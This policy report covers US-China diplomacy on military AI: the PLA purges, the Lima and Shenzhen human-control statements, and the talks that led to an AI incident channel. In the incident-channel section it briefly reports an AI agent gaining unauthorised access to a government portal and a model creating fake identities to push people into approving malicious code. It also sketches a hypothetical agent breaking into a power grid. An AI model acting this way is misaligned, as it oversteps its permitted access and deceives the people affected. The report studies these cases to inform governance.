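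In July 2025 a commentary in the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill people indiscriminately and called for research into the legal and ethical problems. Army newspapers do not usually raise such concerns before the robots have reached the battlefield.

Chinese leaders also worry about the competence of PLA officers, and use the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make sound decisions. Probasco and colleagues think this concern is one reason the PLA is interested in decision-support software.

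This is a problem for human control because the officers who most need the software's advice are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. A weak commander may formally approve every strike but simply follow the software's recommendations.

Qi argues that AI is spreading through many parts of a large system, so keeping a person "controlling the button" isn't enough. By the time a general decides, software may have chosen which satellite images he sees and ranked his options. Both governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Qi's argument applies there too.

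### The purges to late 2026

A handful of corruption cases, several of them in the Rocket Force, grew into the largest purge in the PLA's history. Lin and colleagues counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially removed between 2022 and February 2026, and another 65 who were missing or seemed to be under investigation. The second count is less certain because the researchers often identified these officers by their absence from important meetings. Together, the 101 cases affect about half of the PLA's senior posts.

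The Equipment Development Department has an especially bad record. The Swedish institute ISDP (2026) lists both Li Shangfu and Zhang Youxia among the department's former heads, and its latest director was missing by early 2026. Li and his predecessor as defence minister, Wei Fenghe, have since received suspended death sentences for corruption.

The case against Zhang Youxia took most of 2026:

- In January the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli.
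- On 28 August both lost their seats on the state CMC, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported.
- On 21 September the Politburo expelled them from the Party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gave the charges as forming cliques, disloyalty and taking huge bribes, and said that military prosecutors would take over.
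- On 29 October the Party's Central Committee confirmed the earlier purges, according to Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, put the number of Party expulsions that day at 33.

The charges are more detailed than the August announcement, but they don't refer to any particular weapon or decision. No senior officer seems to have been publicly punished for a failure involving AI.

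Xi has filled some of the gaps. In August, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported new full generals in key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

### What the purges do to oversight

John Culver, a former American intelligence analyst, argues in the CSIS collection that the purges will make the PLA more politically reliable, even if it fights less well for a few years. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers improves combat effectiveness (*China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). Tian's argument has some merit for AI, because a buyer who fears inspectors has less reason to accept a bribe for software that doesn't work.

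By contrast, Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University thinks the CMC itself no longer functions as an effective decision-making body. Its only remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in political and disciplinary work. Neither he nor Xi has commanded the kind of joint operation in which the PLA would use AI, and the commission now has no senior operational commander to question a plan.

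Lin and colleagues, however, found little disruption to the PLA's routine operations in 2025, and activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea increased. Larger exercises were disrupted more. In 2024 the PLA took three or four days to respond to events in Taiwan with a major exercise, but in April 2025 it took 19 days and the drill was smaller. Politics may explain part of the delay. If these findings carry over to AI, small purchases probably go ahead as usual, while decisions that need several forces to cooperate take longer.

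Thomas Christensen of CSIS fears that officers will stop giving Xi honest advice, especially if the dismissed generals lost their posts partly for doubting his goals. One of those goals is an AI-enabled army. If an engineer finds that a targeting system fails in fog, superiors who know what happened to their predecessors may hesitate to pass on the report. But fear might also lead officers to order extra tests to avoid blame for an accident. Suyash Desai likewise thinks the PLA's training could become more cautious and scripted, or simply more disciplined.

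*Thoughts on China*, a blog, argues that the Discipline Inspection Commission has gained power at the expense of the Political Work Department. The inspectors deter and remove wrongdoers, while the political officers also choose people for promotion and look after morale. Neither group specialises in testing software. Inspectors can trace the payments behind a rigged tender, but they would need technical help to discover that an honest supplier had trained its model on bad data.

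How much the purges matter for military AI depends on how closely the Party supervises military work. Many analysts assume that it leaves the PLA some autonomy in military affairs. *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders, 2026) examines that assumption. If these analysts are right, officers and engineers still make most of the technical choices about AI, and the purges mainly change who makes them.

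The purges have probably strengthened Xi's control over officers' loyalty and money, but left him with fewer experienced people who could tell him that a system is unsafe. This could change. Wuthnow expects the next generation of generals to be better educated and more comfortable with technology, and Hart thinks Xi may favour officers who have worked with AI.

James Char, a PLA specialist in Singapore, doesn't expect Xi to fill the CMC's empty seats until the Party congress in late 2027. Until then, foreign governments that want to discuss military AI will have very few senior Chinese generals to talk to. Lin and colleagues question whether the acting commanders have the authority or experience to handle an accident.

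## The agreements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Almost all the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding comes from Bessent.

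### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout adds, in a separate and softer sentence, that they stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China confirmed both points, though not immediately. Its first account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but not the one on military AI. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a longer version with both, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI in any of these texts, but Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international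 AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning explicit by describing human control "instead of AI".

The phrase "the decision to use" in the Lima statement clearly covers only the leader's decision to order a nuclear strike. Before that decision, sensors detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, and staff present the leader with options. Afterward, officers pass on the order and crews carry it out.

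Two months earlier, about 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a broader text at a conference in Seoul. It called for human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which would include much of the work before and after the leader's choice. China did not endorse it. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wouldn't explain, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Lima statement's narrower wording may have made it easier for Beijing to accept.

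### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Bessent described the newer understanding in a CNBC interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, but his wording varied. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

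These versions differ widely in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of route or a computer's choice of which truck carries the ammunition. "Major military actions" would leave out nearly everything an army does in peacetime. Bessent didn't say what makes an action major, so it isn't clear whether sinking a patrol boat would count. The last version covers only the start of an operation, so a general could order an attack and then let AI choose every target.

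"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who receives a message about a strike is involved in it, even if he has no time to stop it.

Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't record any agreement on military decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was his own proposal, and it concerned AI in general. He had already used the phrase at the White House in September (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

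There are two plausible explanations. Xi may have repeated his usual position and Trump's team may have taken it as an agreement, or the two leaders may have agreed on something that Beijing chose not to publicise. The Xinhua account does report a different agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it did not omit everything the leaders agreed. Chinese state television also reported the leaders' September agreement on a channel for AI incidents, which CBS News covered in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

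The Trump administration had given a one-sided account before. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Trump claimed "a very good understanding" on denuclearisation after the Beijing summit in May, but Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

China's silence on the Shenzhen understanding is not a denial. Its first account of the 2024 Lima meeting also left out the sentence on human control, but a second account included it within hours. Two weeks after Shenzhen, neither government seemed to have published an agreed text. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how the understanding would work. For now, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment. Bessent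 also has no authority over the armed forces that would have to carry it out.

### Who can order a nuclear strike

#### The American president

An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. A military aide who travels with the president carries a briefcase containing attack options. To order one, the president contacts a military command centre, proves his or her identity with codes printed on a card and chooses an option. The command centre then sends a coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers.

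The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without formal approval from Congress, the Secretary of War or anyone else. The codes establish only that the order came from the president, not whether it is wise. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, but in a crisis they might have only minutes to recognise one. The Lima statement doesn't change this, because it requires a human decision but allows one person to make it.

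In the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after the Lima meeting, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard is the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, which means a person must do something, such as turn a key, before a missile leaves its silo. The policy also covers the checks that confirm an order is genuine.

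But the provision is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it doesn't keep AI out of the warning systems that inform the president. Biden's 2022 nuclear policy review covered more, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president and carrying out his orders. A later administration can replace such a review without congressional approval. The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI in launch decisions would limit AI's role in the decision itself more strictly.

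#### China's military commission

China's 2006 defence white paper put its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission (CMC). Xi, as chairman, decides for the CMC, so the final decision is presumably his. Beijing has not published whether other members must agree, how missile crews confirm that an order is genuine, or who would take over if nobody could reach him. The purges have left only one general on the CMC to advise him.

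Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The United States makes no such promise. Under China's policy, Xi could order a nuclear strike only after somebody else had used nuclear weapons. His decision would therefore depend on knowing whether an attack had really begun, which AI may soon help determine.

For decades China reduced the risk of a hasty mistake by storing most of its warheads separately from its missiles. The Pentagon's recent reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", which means launching after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. China would regard such a launch as retaliation, but if the warning were false, it would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

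China doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of the American provision on AI.

### Three hard cases

The table applies the Lima statement and two of Bessent's versions to three uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Lima statement | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering early warning data | Allowed, if a person decides on nuclear use | A person must take part in judging the warning | Probably allowed, since a warning isn't an action |
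| Recommending targets | Allowed, if a person decides on nuclear use; no limit on other strikes | Allowed, if a person takes part | Allowed, if a person takes part in major strikes; no limit on minor ones |
| Running a fast missile defence | Not covered | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Probably allowed |

#### Early warning

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. Detecting the missile, confirming the attack and briefing the leader leave perhaps ten minutes for a decision. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data could leave more time to decide. It might also identify a false alarm caused by a faulty sensor. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the US nuclear forces, made a similar argument for AI in October 2024, while insisting that it must never make the decision.

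Nuclear warning systems have given false alarms before. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly dismissed a warning of five American missiles, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more. In both cases, officers could check the computer's conclusion against something else. If one AI model processes all the evidence, an officer may lose that independent check.

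The problem is worse when the event is rare. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every true one. A leader who has heard that the system is right 99.99% of the time could easily conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. He would still control the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but he would base it on a misunderstanding.

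#### Recommending targets

In September 2026 CNN reported a near miss involving an American patrol at sea, and Chinese state television retold the story in 央视新闻's programme on China, the United States and AI. An analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and US forces prepared to board the ship. Just before they acted, an officer rechecked the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped to write it.

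People were involved throughout. If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have met all of Bessent's versions of the rule, because an officer would have ordered it. Someone prevented the mistake because they had the time, the authority and enough suspicion to check the report. The incident supports human review, but it also shows that a person gives little protection if they don't know where their information came from.

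Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wrote an essay for Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by American and Chinese experts. He compares systems that wait for a person's approval, those that act under supervision, and those that act without approval or supervision. He would allow the last kind for some surveillance and supply work, but not for nuclear command or identifying targets in lethal operations. He also warns that human control often amounts to a formal approval with little real chance to intervene.

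A conventional strike can also create a nuclear danger. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the two versions are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose an American targeting program recommends attacking a DF-26 base, and an officer approves a strike with conventional bombs. The Lima statement doesn't apply, because nobody has decided to use nuclear weapons, but Chinese commanders might still conclude that the United States is trying to destroy their nuclear forces.

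#### Defences faster than people

A sea-skimming missile flying at more than twice the speed of sound can reach a ship about half a minute after appearing over the horizon. The crew may not have time to approve each shot, so navies have guns and interceptors that can fire automatically. The American directive on autonomous weapons exempts many of these defences from senior review.

If "any military decisions" means that a person must approve every shot, both navies would have to give up a defence they consider essential, which they are very unlikely to do. If switching the system on in the morning counts as human involvement, the rule changes almost nothing. The phrase "major military actions" avoids this problem, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action.

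A mistake by a defensive system can still have serious consequences. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot system identified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had very little time to question the identification, and the system shot down the jet, killing both airmen. Britain was an ally, and the two countries investigated the accident. A similar error between American and Chinese forces near Taiwan could start the kind of major military action that Bessent wants people to control.

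### Why neither side can check

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software its officers use. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, writes in his essay for Sisson's collection that the same AI software can run on civilian and military networks, and that a drone or satellite with AI looks much like one without it. Inspectors who examined the software closely enough to be sure what it does might learn how to defeat it, so neither military has much reason to let them in.

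Even full access to the code would leave questions about human control. A program might require an officer to press a button, but the code wouldn't show how long the officer had to think or whether officers had been punished for refusing. A military could also show inspectors one version and later install another. Neither text defines terms such as "control" or "major", so the two governments could see the same evidence and disagree about whether either had broken its promise.

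### What the promises are worth

Sullivan made the best case for the Lima statement on the day it was issued. He called it the first statement of its kind by the two countries and said that they had to start somewhere. He saw no imminent risk that either would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He thought the greater danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in these fields. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written a year later for the same exchange as Sun's essay, Xiao (2025) called the understanding a valuable precedent because it showed that national security concerns needn't rule out agreement.

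Such a statement can also help inside each government, because an officer who objects to automating part of the launch process can point to something the head of state has endorsed. If each side believes the other keeps people in charge, it has less reason to automate its own response out of fear of being too slow.

Critics can use Sullivan's own words to argue that the leaders gave up nothing by promising not to give AI the nuclear decision, since nobody planned to do so. Both leaders also have a strong personal reason to keep that power. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would honour the statement, he answered, "No, obviously not". Trump hasn't publicly abandoned it, but he rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

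The critics are right that the governments gave up little, but their promise can still have some value. Both governments used matching wording in the Lima statement, and a leader who broke it would have to explain why. The Shenzhen understanding would restrict far more than the Lima statement if "any" were taken literally, which is a good reason to doubt that either military has accepted it.

Kahl suggests narrower promises that would require the two militaries to give up more. One would add to the Lima statement a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Another would require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when a Chinese fighter intercepts an American aircraft. Neither would be easy to verify, but each covers a specific action that a pilot or a cyber unit could recognise and avoid. Trump and Xi could make the Shenzhen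 understanding similarly specific when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

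## The government talks on AI from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China have tried twice to set up regular talks between officials on AI. Two leaders can agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons in a single meeting, but comparing test methods or warning each other about an AI accident takes officials who meet repeatedly and know whom to call. The first attempt ended after one meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The second began with the Beijing summit of May 2026 and by early December had led to one confirmed round of talks and an agreement to create a channel for AI incidents.

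### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to establish government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, as Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported. Their officials met on 14 May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and military policy, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials also attended. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) listed six Chinese bodies: the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission (NDRC), the CAC, the industry ministry (MIIT) and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

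The Americans explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Neither complaint was likely to succeed, because a regional department of China's foreign ministry could do little about how Chinese security agencies used AI, and the Biden administration had no intention of trading away its chip controls.

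Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That fairly describes who led, but the bodies that write most of China's AI rules also joined the Chinese delegation as supporting agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Brookings also says the talks focused on military uses of AI. If so, both delegations lacked important people, since the White House statement lists no defence ministry official on either side.

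The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs, China saw it partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate change, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. A meeting that produces no results can still help steady the relationship, but it doesn't help manage AI risks.

### Why no second round followed

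Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the talks modest. The two presidents, rather than the officials at the talks, issued the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024.

Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel and Center's position both ended with the change of government in January 2025, and attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Chhabra, for example, left the White House and later joined Anthropic. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), one outgoing official recalled urging the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but said the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem very interested.

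Turnover can't be the whole explanation, because Biden's team stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without holding another round. The officials had no joint project between meetings, so nobody in either government had a deadline or much to lose if the talks lapsed.

The gap lasted more than two years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called this remarkable, given the speed of AI development and the growing number of incidents involving frontier models (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

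### From Beijing to New York

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, changed minds in Washington and Beijing. In the days before Trump's visit to Beijing, officials quietly explored reviving the talks and creating an emergency channel. Press reports collected by Fudan University already named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the likely American lead.

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices, so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Its statement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date,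 participants or agenda and did not mention Bessent's protocol.

Little happened in public over the summer. In July Bessent held a video call with Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade, who complained about recent American trade curbs. The call seems to have produced no result on AI. The same month Reuters reported that Bessent would lead AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to try to agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

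The talks took place in New York on 19 and 20 September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | Tarun Chhabra (NSC) and Seth Center (State Department) | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | He Lifeng, vice premier |
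| Others publicly named | US Commerce Department; five other Chinese bodies, including the CAC and MIIT | Jamieson Greer, US trade representative |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | One subject within trade talks |
| Known proposal | None for a standing mechanism | American proposal for incident warnings |

Afterwards Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The proposal was much narrower than the protocol he had described in May. It would let the two governments warn each other without first agreeing on how companies should secure their models.

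Chinese accounts were vaguer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, but gave no details of the AI discussions. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and the negotiators had kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 24 September the commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

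### Two texts for one agreement

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, at an awkward moment for talks on AI safety. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had recently called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China, although he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese state media accused Amodei of scaremongering to keep America ahead. At the summit, though, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to China's account (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

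The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing released its own list within hours. The English version is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which differs slightly from Xinhua's Chinese version.

| | White House | China, in English | China, in Chinese |
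|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it | They agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In November this year |
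| Channel | A "bilateral" one for SI incidents | A "bilateral" one for AI incidents | One for AI incidents, without the word "bilateral" |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Neither Chinese version mentions this, and Chinese officials still say "AI". For now the difference doesn't change what the dialogue covers, because Trump's renaming order kept the existing legal definition of AI. If Congress later gave "super intelligence" a narrower meaning, American officials might argue that an accident with an ordinary system falls outside the channel.

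The American wording on dates would have allowed a meeting in October, but the Chinese wording would not. The Chinese text omits "bilateral", but this probably doesn't change the meaning, since the sentence begins with "the two sides". Both governments call the November meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests that they count New York as the first.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the dialogue as regular, but neither government's wording specifies how often it will meet or who will lead it. The Chinese list puts AI under a separate heading from trade, and the foreign ministry spoke about the AI talks four days after the commerce ministry did. He Lifeng may therefore share leadership of the dialogue with diplomats or hand it over to them.

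The two governments also disagree on where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). The governments can warn each other about accidents without settling this disagreement, but it would become a problem if they tried to write common rules.

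CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed the dialogue among the new mechanisms but noted that competition over technology remained unresolved.

### The incident channel

The published agreement on the channel is one sentence long in each language. It commits the two governments only to setting up a way to communicate about AI incidents.

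"Incident" has no public definition. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of "serious" ones. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give.

Two cases from 2026 show why a threshold is hard to set. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both were plainly AI incidents, but it is much less clear whether either threatened national security. An official who had to decide within an hour might know only that a login had failed oddly.

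A low threshold would produce many warnings about trivial events, and officials might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, a government would have to be fairly sure of the damage before sending a warning, and by then the other government might have reached its own conclusions.

As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also haven't said publicly whether one must send a warning, whether the other must answer, or whether the channel covers military AI. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it probably wasn't working yet.

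A September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi was more specific. They agreed that each country should respond in a timely way when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. They also planned a hotline for requests that ran into trouble and named the departments that would oversee the arrangement, including America's Homeland Security and China's police and intelligence ministries. These details weren't enough to sustain the arrangement, which faded during Trump's first term, but officials in 2015 at least knew who was responsible for responding. The 2026 negotiators may have settled such questions privately.

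### An AI agent breaks in by accident

Suppose an American company asks an AI agent to find weaknesses in a copy of a power company's network. An engineer forgets to disconnect the test computer from the internet. The agent finds a real power company in Jiangsu that runs the same software, mistakes it for part of the exercise and breaks in. The engineers notice six hours later and shut the agent down.

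#### In Washington

The company's lawyers would first ask whom they have to tell. California's narrow reporting duty probably wouldn't apply, since nobody was hurt. The company would more likely call Jay Clayton, whose AI task force has asked for such reports, or the cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Someone then has to decide whether to warn Beijing. Bessent negotiated the channel, but he can't read the agent's logs and has no authority over the people who can. The NSA might object that a full account would reveal a software flaw it uses for spying. The company might worry about lawsuits. If the agencies disagreed, the White House would have to decide, and the warning would become less useful the longer they argued.

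#### In Beijing

Meanwhile the Jiangsu company has found the intruder. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant incident. The police, the CAC and the national emergency response centre for networks, CNCERT/CC, would soon know. They would trace the attack to a rented server in the United States.

An intrusion into a power grid looks much the same whether a spy or a malfunctioning program carried it out. China's intelligence ministry publicly accused the NSA in October 2025 of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time, so its analysts could readily blame the NSA for such an intrusion. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that amid such mistrust, other governments could easily take AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China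 US launch AI dialogue* makes the same point about malfunctioning systems.

If the American warning goes to He Lifeng's staff, they have to pass it to people outside his authority. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, and the PLA's Cyberspace Force answers to the Central Military Commission. Only Xi has authority over all of them. An officer preparing a response might learn of the warning too late or not at all.

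The warning would also have to be believable, since a government whose hackers had been caught might blame an AI accident too. The Americans could help by giving the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used, a list of what it touched and the name of an engineer who could answer questions. Speed would be the best evidence, because a spy who wants to stay in a network doesn't tell its owner. A warning that arrived before the victim noticed anything would be fairly convincing, but the same message would look like an excuse if it came after a Chinese protest.

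#### The same accident in reverse

If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into an American water utility, the CAC might not hear of it at first. Its rules on generative AI don't cover models not offered to the public, and the laboratory's managers might hope that the Americans wouldn't notice. Once the CAC knew, Cai Qi could quickly tell Xi, but the leaders would still have to choose someone to tell Washington. The foreign ministry is used to delivering messages, but it would depend on the CAC or the police for the facts.

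The Americans would be suspicious too. US agencies have accused a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon of hiding in American water and power networks to prepare for a possible war. CISA would help the utility, the FBI would investigate and the NSA would try to work out who was responsible. All three would probably start by assuming it was Volt Typhoon.

The two governments can lower these risks by holding scenario exercises, jointly or in parallel. The scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* recommends such exercises, but thinks a sweeping cooperation agreement is unrealistic. An exercise based on the Jiangsu case would quickly show each side whether its warning reached anyone who could use it.

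### What happened in November

Bessent set out his agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, which he said should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Officials would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' report on the speech also mentions the direct alert channel.

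The two countries would start an exchange on testing from uneven positions. China's filing standard is public but barely measures dangerous capabilities, while the American framework is secret. Bessent's officials could describe general methods, such as how evaluators try to get around a model's safeguards. They could hardly share the NSA's classified benchmark, which would show Beijing how capable the agency thinks AI is at hacking.

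When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for more communication on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders as warm towards each other but still divided over chips and export controls. On 20 November, Bessent gave his account of an understanding on military AI.

It isn't clear whether officials held the promised November exchange. By early December neither government seemed to have announced one. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or they may have missed the date. The silence is weak evidence that no formal session happened, because Bessent briefed reporters on the New York talks the same evening, China's commerce ministry confirmed them within four days, and neither government would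 have had an obvious reason to hide a second round.

The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi would meet for the fourth time this year. In September both said they intended to attend each other's summits. The United States had already cut back the G20's agenda by July, and sources described the event as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting (Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). Washington has also asked the G20 to stay out of governing AI, so any result on AI would more likely come from the two leaders than from the group. No AI agenda for their meeting seems to be public.

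### Finance and trade officials in charge

Putting Bessent and He Lifeng in charge of the AI talks solved one problem with the Geneva talks, which was that a department head in China's foreign ministry has to persuade several ministries before he can promise anything. He Lifeng sits in the Politburo, and Bessent can take a proposal directly to Trump. They went from Bessent's proposal in New York to a summit agreement on a channel in four days.

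Tariffs and market access matter so much to both countries that their trade talks had reached an eighth round by September, so AI can stay on the agenda even in months with little to report. Finance officials also have some experience with emergency contacts. In August 2024, the US Treasury and China's central bank exchanged lists of people to call during financial trouble.

Bessent knows more about frontier models than his title suggests because he took part in the voluntary review of new models, the AI task force and the dispute over Fable 5. He Lifeng has no comparable role in Chinese AI policy. The CAC, the science ministry and MIIT all report to other senior leaders.

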